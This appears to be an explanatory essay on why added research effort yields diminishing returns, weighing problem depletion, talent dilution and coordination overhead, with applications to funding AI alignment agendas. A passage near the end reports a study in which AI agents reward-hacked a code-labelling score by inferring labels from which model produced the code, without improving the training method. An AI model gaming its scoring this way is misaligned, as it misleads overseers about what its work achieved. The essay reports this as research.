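# Problem depletion, talent dilution and coordination overhead as causes of diminishing research returns

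## Three reasons extra research effort yields less

Research usually has diminishing returns. When a group working on one problem doubles in size, its output tends to grow by less than double. Economists have studied this pattern for decades, mostly in whole economies and industries, and usually name three causes: researchers use up the easiest problems, the people who join later are less talented, or a larger group loses more of its time to coordination and duplicated work.

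The causes matter to anyone who pays for research. Suppose a funder supports one line of work in AI alignment, and each researcher it adds produces fewer results than the last. It can move the money to another line of work, change whom it hires, or change how the researchers organise themselves, but it can't determine which to do from the diminishing returns alone.

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It belongs to technical AI safety, which Arb Research, a group that reviews the field every year, describes as technical work to keep future systems from having large unintended bad effects. An agenda is a line of research with its own problems and methods, which a funder can support separately. One agenda is sparse coding. Many concepts overlap in a language model's internal activity, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate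 them into features that a person can read, hoping to detect deception. *Sparse Coding*, the Arb review's entry on this agenda, puts its staff at 50 to 100 full-time workers. In another agenda, debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers too hard to check directly. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the gaps in that method, and the alignment team at UK AISI, a British government institute, has built one of its research agendas on them. Funders can also move money between closely related agendas. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda close to sparse coding, with perhaps 30 to 60 full-time staff, that applies lighter tools to concrete safety problems.

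### Marginal and average returns

Suppose 20 researchers on an agenda produce 40 results a year. The funder pays for ten more, and the 30 produce 50. The average return, which is total output divided by total effort, has fallen from 2.0 results per researcher to 1.67. The marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of effort, is ten results for ten people, or 1.0. A funder deciding on the next ten positions needs the marginal return, because the average is raised by the more productive early positions.

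The marginal return is different from the newcomers' own output. The ten might publish 16 of the 50 results while the original 20 publish 34, down from 40, because they now spend part of each week supervising. The newcomers then average 1.6 results each, close to the original researchers' 1.7, but the marginal return is still 1.0 because the total rose by only ten. Hiring them can still be worthwhile if one result per added researcher is more than the same salary would buy in another agenda.

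### The three causes

Problem depletion means that returns fall because researchers have already solved or taken the most tractable or valuable problems. Economists call this "fishing out". In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) explains the analogy with a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each new fish may be harder to catch than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same reasoning to AI software, where developers make the easiest improvements first. In sparse coding, once one team has extracted readable features from a language model, the next team must find something harder or less interesting to show.

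A depleted research agenda is different from one that never had much to offer. The critiques that *Sparse Coding* lists include a post with "Deprioritising SAE Research" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder) in its title, which reports negative results from practical uses of the method. Such disappointment may mean that researchers have learned how little the results were worth, which is a reason to leave but is not problem depletion.

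Talent dilution means that returns fall because each added researcher is, on average, less able at the work than those already there. If a funder ranks 100 applicants and hires the first ten, doubling the programme adds numbers eleven to twenty. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, state that average ability falls when the marginal entrant, who joins only because the funder paid for another position, is less able than the average researcher. Growth can instead raise the average if the ablest candidates had stayed away for better-paid jobs and a larger programme draws them in. Average ability usually falls, and as an example Ekerdt and Wu cite Danish data from Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when a 2002 policy expanded enrolment.

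The third cause, coordination overhead, is the time and effort people spend communicating, dividing and integrating work instead of doing it. Five researchers who must all keep in touch form ten pairs, and fifteen form 105. A team of five can settle its plans over lunch, but a team of fifteen probably needs a planning meeting, a rule for who may change the shared code, and someone who spends half the week combining everyone's work.

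Duplicated work is effort lost because several people or teams do the same thing. Economists call this stepping on toes, and their standard example is the patent race, in which several firms run parallel programmes and only one gets the patent. In alignment, two laboratories might train autoencoders on the same open model and publish the same findings a month apart. Duplication often happens because people did not communicate, whereas overhead is the effort they spend communicating. A weekly call between the two laboratories would add overhead but reduce duplication, so a funder that treats them as one quantity can easily make things worse. Some repetition is also useful. Paulo and Belrose, in a paper that *Sparse Coding* lists, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which nobody would know if each run had happened only once.

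### The idea production function

Economists often write the relation between effort and new results as a single formula, which goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·L^λ

- A is the stock of past results, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive.
- L is the current research workforce.
- θ (theta) is a constant that scales the whole and absorbs whatever the formula leaves out.
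- φ (phi) gives the effect of past results on the yield of new effort.
- λ (lambda) gives the effect of the size of the workforce on output at one moment, with the stock of past results held fixed.

φ reflects both depletion and the help that earlier results give later researchers, who inherit methods, software and proofs. Economists call this help standing on shoulders. As Jones explains in *Growth and Ideas*, φ is the net of the two effects, so when it is below zero, depletion outweighs the help. If an agenda's stock of results quadruples, the same people produce half as many new results when φ is −0.5 and twice as many when it is +0.5. φ can therefore be positive despite a good deal of depletion, provided that the inherited tools more than make up for it.

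Growth economists set the bar elsewhere, and this can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures. They usually care about the percentage by which knowledge grows, so they divide both sides of the formula by A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this version:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·L^λ, with β = 1 − φ

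Here the growth rate falls with accumulated knowledge whenever φ is below one. At φ = 0.5, a constant workforce produces more new results every year, but the stock of knowledge grows by a smaller percentage. Ekerdt and Wu would call this declining research productivity, while a funder that counts results would conclude that the agenda is doing well. Models from around 1990 effectively set φ to one, which implies that a larger research workforce raises the growth rate of knowledge. Jones objected in 1995 that this did not fit the record of the industrial countries. Ekerdt and Wu's figures for the United States support his objection, since the number of researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017 while productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

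If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the results produced at that moment. At λ = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 1.41. Jones expects λ to be below one because of duplicated work. Coordination overhead also lowers λ, since it too depends on how many people are working now. The marginal return is always λ times the average return. If λ accounted for the whole shortfall of the agenda with 30 researchers, it would be about 0.55, and the thirty-first researcher would add roughly 0.9 results. The formula cannot describe a badly run group that has grown so large that another member lowers the total, because more people always mean more output when λ is positive.

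Talent dilution has no symbol of its own, because L counts every researcher equally. Ekerdt and Wu include it by replacing the headcount with the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability. If we assume that ability stayed constant, the American data for 1960 to 2017 give a φ of −0.8, which looks like heavy depletion. But Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by about 49 per cent over those years. Once they allow for that fall, the long-run growth rate that such models predict is 1.85 times as high.

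The example with 20 and 30 researchers shows that the totals alone cannot identify the cause of diminishing returns. Thirty people at the old rate would have produced 60 results, but they produced 50. The shortfall could come from a λ of 0.55, from a λ of one with a φ of about −0.26 if the stock of results doubled between the two counts, or from ten newcomers who are half as productive as the original 20, with no depletion or crowding. Published estimates can be ambiguous in the same way. For Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change, Epoch AI estimates the ratio λ/β at 0.83. That ratio could come from a λ of 0.83 with a β of 1, or from a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.6, and crowding would be far worse in the second case.

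The formula also leaves out computing power. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably drive much of the progress in AI software, so researchers alone do not determine it. If an alignment team doubles its staff but keeps the same machines, it may get a low λ because people queue for the machines, even without excess meetings or duplicated projects. Jones also devised the formula for whole economies, where a measure of productivity can stand in for A. An alignment agenda has no agreed unit of results, so the formula is more useful there for sorting causes than for forecasting.

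### Past effort and present size

Under the formula, a funder can also reverse coordination overhead and sometimes dilution by cutting staff, but not depletion. A grows with every result ever produced in the agenda and does not shrink when people leave, so if depletion has halved the yield, dismissing half the researchers will not restore it. L is the current workforce. Cutting a team from 30 to 15 removes most of the pairs who had to keep in touch and many of the chances to duplicate work. Cuts reverse dilution only if the weaker researchers leave. If departures are random, average ability stays the same, and if the best people leave first, it falls further.

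Ekerdt and Wu call talent dilution "transitional" and the losses from a λ below one "permanent", which seems to contradict this. But they are describing an entire economy, in which the share of workers who do research must eventually level off, and dilution with it, while the number of researchers keeps rising with the population. A funder decides how many people work on its agenda, so it can reverse a loss that depends on that number.

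The knowledge built up by past research can make new researchers seem less talented than they are. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Newcomers can respond by specialising more narrowly, which reduces what each can do alone. They may therefore produce less even if they are as talented as the founders of the field. A smaller team would not help, because its members would have just as much to learn.

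Depletion also has a second form, which depends on how much research is being funded now. Within a single round, a funder that can tell good projects from bad ones funds the best first, so the tenth grant goes to the tenth-best project. If ten proposals are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, the first five bring 40 and all ten bring 55. Doubling the budget raises the yield by only 37.5 per cent, even if earlier research exhausted nothing. Funders do rank in this way. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of AI safety work, listed 21 research areas in a call for proposals, starred its favourites and said it had a high bar for certain others. The loss within a round would show up in λ, and a smaller round reverses it. It becomes lasting depletion if no new proposals of the same quality arrive, because the next round then starts with the projects that this one turned down.

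If a research agenda has run out of good problems, better hiring and fewer meetings will recover little of the lost yield. If the newer researchers are weaker or the group has grown too large for the way it is organised, many good problems may remain. A funder that then moves its money to another agenda abandons those problems and may face the same hiring or coordination trouble there.

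## Establishing that returns have fallen

A funder that suspects diminishing returns should check whether returns have fallen before it looks for a cause. It has to decide what to count as output, what to count as input and which years to compare, and each decision can create an apparent decline or hide a real one.

### The model case

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure such a decline. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology, or of a whole economy's productivity, divided by the number of researchers behind it. A fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth as long as this ratio stays constant, but as it falls, the same growth takes more and more of them.

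In their working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by a skilled wage, rather than by counting researchers. The wage is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and the result is the number of "effective researchers" that the money could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million when the wage is $100,000 has 100 of them. If it later spends $30 million when the wage is $150,000, it has 200. Its effort has doubled although its budget has tripled, and if its technology still improves by 5 per cent a year, its research productivity has halved.

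Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of effective researchers needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. For the American economy as a whole, they measure research output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

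The size of the decline depends heavily on whose R&D spending is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent in 2010, and much of its later R&D therefore had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the 18-fold decline shrinks to 8-fold. If they count only Intel, it becomes 347-fold, because Intel was tiny in 1971. A funder that tracks one fast-growing laboratory instead of the whole agenda would exaggerate the decline in the same way.

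The choice of years can reverse the result. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so data ending in 1985 would show research becoming more productive. By 2006, the years saved per trial had fallen from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one.

Research productivity in this sense is an average and does not directly give the marginal return. Chip density grew at the same 35 per cent rate in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the effort. The workforce of 1971 would probably not have sustained that rate in 2014, so the fall in average productivity does not show that the added researchers contributed nothing. Finding the marginal return requires estimating what fewer researchers would have produced in the same year.

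### What the wage adjustment corrects

Dividing research spending by a skilled wage removes pay inflation and counts equipment and materials as effort alongside staff. It also corrects for talent dilution if pay follows ability. Suppose the skilled wage is $100,000. Ten strong researchers paid $200,000 each count as 20 effective researchers, and ten weaker ones paid $100,000 each count as ten. When the weaker group joins, headcount doubles but measured effort rises by only half, so their lower ability does not appear as a fall in productivity.

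However, pay follows ability only loosely. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. In 1976 he earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, while the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516, so he would count as 1.2 effective researchers. If exceptional people earn so little more than their colleagues, the measure counts weaker entrants as nearly their equals and overstates the growth in effort. Ekerdt and Wu attribute part of the measured decline to falling ability.

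As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, in which case the wage series understates how fast pay has risen for someone of constant ability. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they got similar results when they repeated the calculations with output per person instead of the wage.

The adjustment does not correct for duplicated work or coordination overhead. Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of one, so any loss from crowding appears as lower research productivity. When they instead use a λ of 0.75, the halving time of research productivity for the whole economy lengthens from 13 years to 17, and the annual decline for Moore's law slows from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent. Crowding of that size would explain some of the decline but leave most of it unexplained.

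A funder should therefore record spending as well as headcount, though spending discounts weaker newcomers only as far as their salaries do.

### Percentage growth and absolute steps

The strongest dispute about the Moore's law result concerns the unit of output. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves the technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues point out that an idea could equally be defined as adding a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. By the second definition, research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold.

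They also object that the unit changes between cases. Life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line, and for medicine Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage growth. If economists choose the unit to fit the historical trend, output will appear roughly constant whatever happened, and productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb say that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because rising living standards depend on it. If research grows exponentially and progress is only linear, they argue, exponential growth is even harder to achieve. They also ask whether anyone believes that Moore's law needed no more researchers of constant quality in 2005 than in 1975. Guzey and colleagues themselves call it implausible that the number of researchers needed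 stayed constant.

The reply is convincing about exponential growth, but it does not show that each new result takes more research than the last, which would require φ to be below zero. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for Moore's law, which means a φ of 0.8. Absolute gains per chip researcher therefore rose as knowledge accumulated, even while percentage growth per researcher fell 18-fold. For the whole economy, their β is above three, which puts φ far below zero, so research productivity fell whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute steps.

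An alignment funder has to make the same choice. If it wants a list of separate problems solved, it should count steps. But if it needs safety methods to keep pace with AI systems that improve by a percentage annually, a constant number of steps a year may not be enough.

### Separating ideas from growth

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of what researchers discover. Guzey and colleagues note that in the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Recessions, regulation and weak competition can keep productivity low. Even a technical measure such as crop yields depends on more than research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* notes that yields would stagnate if plant breeders kept improving seeds but farmers did not buy them.

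In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) measure separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched patents to records of American firms over more than four decades and found that researchers were becoming more productive at patenting. According to Asterisk's account of this version of the paper, the average firm's patents per dollar of R&D rose by about 50 per cent after 1977, although the figures vary too much to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

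A revised version, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), adds an estimate closer to the marginal return by comparing each firm with itself as its research spending changes. In the late 1970s, 10 per cent more R&D was associated with about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.8 per cent more. At those rates, doubling a firm's research would have raised its patents by about 20 per cent in the first period and 39 per cent in the second. Both figures are well below 100 per cent, so returns were diminishing in both periods, but they did not get worse over time. A funder can easily confuse diminishing returns with a decline over time. If doubling the staff produces less than twice the results, that may have been true of the agenda from the beginning.

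After allowing for research spending, Fort and colleagues also found a statistically significant general decline in patenting in only two of 18 versions of their analysis. Patent growth predicted growth in sales per worker at least as well in the later years as in the earlier ones. The weakening in sales growth per worker, especially after 2002, was in the part that patents did not explain. For manufacturing alone, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reports that the marginal return to R&D, measured in productivity, rose sharply between 1976 and 2018.

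The estimates from Fort and colleagues are not causal, because a firm may spend more on research when it already expects to invent more. Firms also keep some inventions secret, and those may be the ones that have become harder to make. The results also depend on which firms are studied. Among publicly listed companies, which earlier researchers often studied, ordinary patents per dollar of R&D fell. Asterisk notes that the stock-market value of the average patent also fell, so a funder that measured output by market value would have found a decline.

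The findings of Fort and colleagues also conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count patents, which are absolute steps. Absolute steps can become easier to produce while percentage growth becomes harder, as happened with computer chips. Their evidence suggests that depletion is not so severe that researchers find fewer patentable ideas for the same effort, but it does not show that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth.

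A funder can divide alignment work in the same way, into turning research into usable methods and using those methods to make systems safer. If a team develops a good test for deception but no AI company runs it, systems will be no safer, but the research has not become less productive.

### Counting alignment researchers

Headcounts for alignment are rough. A public tally of organisations from September 2025 gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, up from its compiler's estimate of about 300 for 2022. The 2025 entries include roughly 120 in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), 100 in evaluations, 80 in the safety of language models and 200 in miscellaneous research. Extrapolating the tally's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year gives a total of about 740 by October 2026.

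The tally cannot show how many people work on an agenda, because it assigns each organisation to a single area. It puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under miscellaneous research. Arb Research's estimate for sparse coding is more specific, but its range leaves output per person uncertain by a factor of two. A funder would do better to ask the main teams how many staff they had each year.

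The total is probably also too low. It covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics and company researchers who do similar work under another label. It also leaves out several Chinese groups. The tally lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a member of the group put the number at 18.

An undercount has little effect on measured growth if it misses the same share every year, but here the share has probably changed. The 2025 tally includes organisations that the 2022 estimate left out, so some of the apparent doubling comes from better coverage. The 2025 tally's figures for earlier years instead understate growth, because they use each organisation's current staff count for every year since it was founded. For example, they include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

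Errors of this size can create the appearance of a decline. Suppose a panel of experts identifies 30 important results from 2022 and 45 from 2025. If there were 300 researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, output per person fell from 0.10 to 0.075, and the additional 300 people appear to have added only 0.05 each. If there were actually 400 researchers in 2022, output per person was 0.075 in both years.

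### Measuring alignment output

Papers are the easiest output to count, but they may measure activity more than discovery. Bloom and colleagues use medical publications to measure research effort, which is an input, and years of life saved to measure output. An alignment team can also split one finding into three papers, or seem less productive because it spent a year on one ambitious project.

Citations are a better measure of influence, but older papers have had longer to collect them, and a growing field produces more papers to cite earlier ones. Fort and colleagues adjust for age in patents by counting only citations from the first five years, and they exclude a firm's citations of its own patents. The same five-year rule in alignment would exclude all papers published since October 2021, including most work on sparse autoencoders for language models. Researchers also cite papers they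 criticize, so a widely cited method may be one that many tried and abandoned.

Benchmark scores measure performance directly, but they again raise the problem of whether to measure progress in percentages or steps. Suppose a method for detecting deception improves from 60 to 80 per cent correct in one year and from 80 to 90 in the next, with the same staff. Its gain in points halved, but it eliminated half of the remaining errors each year, so by that measure productivity was constant. Scores can also rise because a company released a better underlying model, but researchers can remove that effect by testing old and new methods on the same model. Experiments with AI agents that use scored tasks make such comparisons easier, though few alignment agendas have an agreed score.

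Expert ratings come closest to what a funder wants, because experts can judge whether a result matters. But their standards rise as a field matures, so a finding that impressed them in 2022 may look obvious in 2025. Many qualified raters also work on the agenda they would be judging. A funder can reduce both problems by including raters from other agendas and having one panel score old and new work together. Removing dates and names where possible also helps, although raters will still recognise famous papers.

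No single measure is reliable enough to justify moving money. A fall in papers per researcher could just mean that projects have become larger. A fall in both blind ratings and benchmark gains on a fixed model, with headcounts from the teams, would be much better evidence. The funder can also estimate the marginal return by comparing teams that grew with similar teams that did not over the same years, although the growing teams may have attracted money because they were already doing well.

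### What a decline leaves open

A fall in productivity does not reveal its cause, which may be something other than depletion, dilution or crowding. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) studied American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and concluded that R&D capital, such as equipment, had become scarce, but ideas had not. In alignment research, the comparable shortage would be of computing power.

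The speed of the fall in research productivity does not measure depletion either, because it also depends on how quickly people added effort. By one of the measures that Bloom and colleagues use, productivity fell by 6.1 per cent a year in wheat and 6.8 per cent in computer chips. But chip density was growing by 35 per cent a year and wheat yields by less than 1 per cent. The estimated β, the percentage fall in productivity for each 1 per cent of progress, is 0.2 for chips and 6.8 for wheat, so a given improvement made further progress much harder in wheat. A funder that withdrew first from the field where productivity was falling faster would still have left chips before wheat.

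## Testing whether the easy problems are used up

If problem depletion has lowered an agenda's returns, the next result should take more effort even when the same people work in a team of the same size. Two simple models show how fast that effort can rise, and why it can rise even while the agenda still has plenty of open problems.

### Working down a ranked list

Suppose an agenda has a long list of problems, each of which takes a team one month. The best is worth 100 points, the second 50, the third 33, and the k-th 100/k. The team knows the order and works from best to worst. The first ten problems are worth a total of 293 points, the next ten 67, and problems 91 to 100 about 10.

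The total grows roughly with the logarithm of the number solved, so every doubling of that number adds about 69 points. The team needs ten months to go from 10 problems to 20, but 100 months to go from 100 to 200. Returns fall even though nobody has become less able or lost time in meetings, and the list never runs out. Researchers can therefore be right that there is plenty left to do, and a funder can be right that returns are falling.

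Depletion also gets worse along this list. Every further 69 points halves the yield, so φ falls from about −2.9 after ten problems to about −5.2 after 100. A funder that estimated φ from the early years and assumed it would stay constant would expect too much from the later ones.

Real problems take different amounts of time, and a sensible team ranks them by value per month. It solves a 30-point problem that takes one month before a 100-point problem that takes a year. So later results can be more valuable than early ones even though the value produced per month has fallen, and a panel that rated only the finished papers would miss the depletion.

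### Searching for something better

Researchers often try one design after another, such as designs for a test that detects deception, and keep the best. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as this kind of search. Each attempt is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and only a draw that beats the best so far counts as progress. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum explains that the distribution of undiscovered techniques stays fixed, so as existing techniques improve, researchers have to search longer to find a better one.

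Suppose the quality of an attempt follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most attempts are poor, about 5 per cent score above 3, and fewer than 1 per cent score above 5. The expected best of 10 attempts is 2.93 and the expected best of 100 is 5.19, so the last 90 attempts add less than the first 10. The k-th attempt raises the expected best by 1/k, so these figures equal the totals from the ranked list divided by 100.

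Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that after K attempts, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1 in K for any continuous distribution. A falling success rate is therefore normal in a search with a fixed distribution, and it does not show how much improvement is left, which depends on how common extremely good results are. They are much more common in a Pareto distribution than in an exponential one. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2, the expected best result is 5.7 after 10 attempts and 17.7 after 100. Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply it by about three, whereas in the exponential case they add about 2.3.

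In the Pareto case the model becomes the idea production function, where λ is one and φ is one minus the tail exponent, which here makes it −1. Progress can then stay exponential if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Kortum uses this to explain why American productivity kept growing while research employment rose sharply and patenting stayed roughly constant. But the flat patent series covers only inventions first patented in the United States, and Kortum concedes that a count of all American patents would slope upwards. Kortum's model also predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas, whereas Jones notes that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially over time.

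New findings can become rarer even when the remaining problems are no harder than the solved ones. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares discovery to collecting a set of coupons at random. If 100 problems are equally easy and researchers choose among them without knowing which ones others have solved, their first 100 attempts will solve about 63. The next 100 will add only 23, because most of those attempts repeat earlier work. A shared list of solved problems would remove most of that loss, so a funder should check for repeated work before blaming depletion.

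### What refills the stock

Both models assume that nothing new arrives. Kortum mentions that research successes could create general knowledge that improves the whole distribution, but leaves this for later work.

New instruments can renew the supply of easy problems. Arbesman notes in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) that better technology lets scientists detect things that were previously too hard to find, and that the sensitivity of particle accelerators and radio telescopes has grown exponentially. Software has similar cases. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) plots the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish, which jumped in 2020 when its developers began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. Epoch AI suggests that faster hardware has helped software research more generally, because it lets programmers try more complex algorithms.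 If so, researchers whose computing power stopped growing might run out of easy problems sooner.

Old ideas can also combine into new ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares this to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. If researchers can include or leave out each of ten components, they have 1,024 possible combinations, and an eleventh component doubles the number. Jones shows that this doubling can keep the steps from shrinking. With the exponential distribution above, each new component raises the expected best by about 0.69 if researchers test every combination.

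Researchers can rarely test every possible combination of ideas. Weitzman argues that growth is limited by people's capacity to turn a mass of possible ideas into usable ones. Most combinations may be useless, as the economist George Akerlof is said to have suggested by asking whether they aren't like chicken ice cream. If 1 combination in K works, a team that can test 100 a year faces the same odds on each test, however many it has not tried. A new component helps the team only if it improves the typical combination or if the team can tell in advance which combinations are worth testing.

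In alignment, new AI models can replenish the supply of easy problems because they fail in new ways. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, asked AI agents to improve a training method and scored them on how well the resulting model could label computer code as correct or incorrect. The agents worked out which pieces of code came from the same AI model and which models were usually right, so they could predict the labels without improving the method. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some of it surprised the team.

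A failure of this kind gives evaluation designers a new problem to study, but it gives one to researchers working on debate or sparse coding only if their methods can help detect or prevent it. New models can therefore keep supplying the field with problems while a particular agenda is running out of them.

### Signs of depletion and how they mislead

The most direct sign that the easy problems are used up is that the same people, in a team of the same size, produce less than they used to. Weaker recruits and a larger group cannot explain that. However, the people may have less time for research, because the founders of a successful agenda often spend more of each week reviewing papers and advising newcomers. The funder should therefore compare output per hour of research rather than output per person. Researchers may also have more to read before they can start on a new problem, which economists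 call the burden of knowledge.

Funders also tend to notice a team just after an exceptional result, so an ordinary year that follows will look like a decline even if the team's prospects have not changed. Comparing all the teams that started at the same time, including those nobody noticed, reduces this error. Teams may also stop reporting some of their results. Kortum considers whether inventors patented a smaller share of their inventions, which would lower patents per researcher even if inventions were no harder to find. An alignment team in a company that has become more secretive would appear to be running out of easy problems for the same reason.

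Another sign of depletion is that the remaining problems take equally skilled people longer to solve. The list of open problems is a poor guide to this, because researchers solve the easy ones quickly. Suppose 20 new problems arise every year, of which 18 take a month to solve and two take three years. On average, 1.5 easy problems and six hard ones will be open at any time. Four-fifths of the open problems are then hard, even though nine-tenths of new problems are easy and the supply of easy ones isn't shrinking.

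A better test is to group problems by the year they were first posed and count how many were solved within a year of being posed. The time limit has to be the same for every group. Otherwise the latest problems will seem easier than they are, because researchers have so far solved only the quick ones. Each group must also include problems that people attempted and abandoned, which rarely appear in papers.

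Depletion is also a more likely cause if a new tool restores a yield that had fallen, because the tool may let researchers make improvements they couldn't make with the old ones. But a tool can raise output for other reasons. It might let weaker researchers do work that used to need an expert, or reduce the time a large team spends combining its code. It might also speed up all research, including research in agendas that never declined.

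A funder can distinguish these cases by looking at what researchers did with the tool. If they solved problems that capable people had tried and abandoned, depletion is a good explanation. If they did the same kind of work as before in less time, and a healthy agenda gained just as much from the tool, the recovery is weak evidence for or against depletion.

### Discoveries that become smaller

Arbesman tried to measure depletion directly in three sciences where the size of each discovery is on record. He assumed that large minor planets and large mammals are easier to find than small ones, and that heavy chemical elements are harder to find because they are rare and unstable. He averaged the size of each year's discoveries, then fitted a curve that declines by a constant percentage.

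The average diameter of newly found minor planets fell by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1802 and 2008, halving every 28 years. The average weight of newly described mammals fell at nearly the same rate between 1760 and 2003. For elements, ease of discovery took about 93 years to halve. The fitted curve explains 93 per cent of the variation for minor planets, but only 31 per cent for mammals and 35 per cent for elements, so the rates for those two are rough.

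The rate of discovery did not fall along with the ease of discovery. Biologists described about 250 new mammal species per decade, and the number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this by multiplying scientific output, which grows, by ease of discovery, which shrinks. A research agenda can be running out of easy problems for a long time while its results still increase, as long as it gains enough people and better equipment.

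The study has no data on effort, so it does not show how much more work each discovery took. Size is also an imperfect measure of how easy something is to find. A better telescope reveals many small objects that earlier astronomers could not see, which lowers the average size of new discoveries even if large objects remain to be found. Arbesman notes that most mammals are small, so part of the decline in size may reflect the mix of species that existed to be found.

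These sciences are also unusually easy to deplete. Astronomers, for example, cannot add large asteroids to the solar system. Some searches of this kind do end, and Arbesman gives the example of the major internal organs of the human body. Ivar Sandström discovered the last of them, the parathyroid gland, in 1880. Alignment researchers study systems that companies keep replacing, so Arbesman's rates of decline should not be applied to alignment research.

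### Returns to software research

Software is closer to alignment work, and the chess engine Stockfish has the best data. Erdil and colleagues analysed its development from 2013 to 2024. They measured output by converting the engine's gains in playing strength into savings in computing power. About 99 rating points equal a doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests run each day on developers' changes.

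They estimate a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Dividing λ by β gives roughly the ratio of 0.83 that Epoch AI reports, but the separate values are more useful to a funder. A β of 0.48 means a φ of 0.52, so the same number of tests produced larger absolute gains in efficiency as the engine improved, and the help from earlier work outweighed depletion. But λ is low, so doubling the tests in a given period raised progress by only about 31 per cent.

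A developer who counted rating points would still have seen depletion. Rating points measure percentage gains in efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency reduced the points gained from the same amount of testing by about 28 per cent. Here too, the answer depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute steps.

The low λ may reflect extra tests going to less promising changes rather than developers getting in each other's way, since the input is tests, not people. Developers may also have run more tests when the engine seemed about to improve, which would bias the estimates in an unknown direction. Erdil and colleagues did not find a way to correct for this. The link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but they call the evidence weaker than they would like and say that a different model could overturn it.

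Most fields do not allow even this much, because effort and accumulated results both grow steadily. Suppose an agenda's workforce grows by a constant 10 per cent a year and its stock of results by a constant 5 per cent. The formula then requires 10λ = 5β, so λ/β is 0.5. That ratio fits λ = 1 and β = 2, which means φ = −1 and heavy depletion. It fits λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6 equally well, but then φ = 0.4, earlier results help more than depletion hurts, and most of the loss comes from the size of the workforce. More years of the same steady growth would not help to distinguish these two cases.

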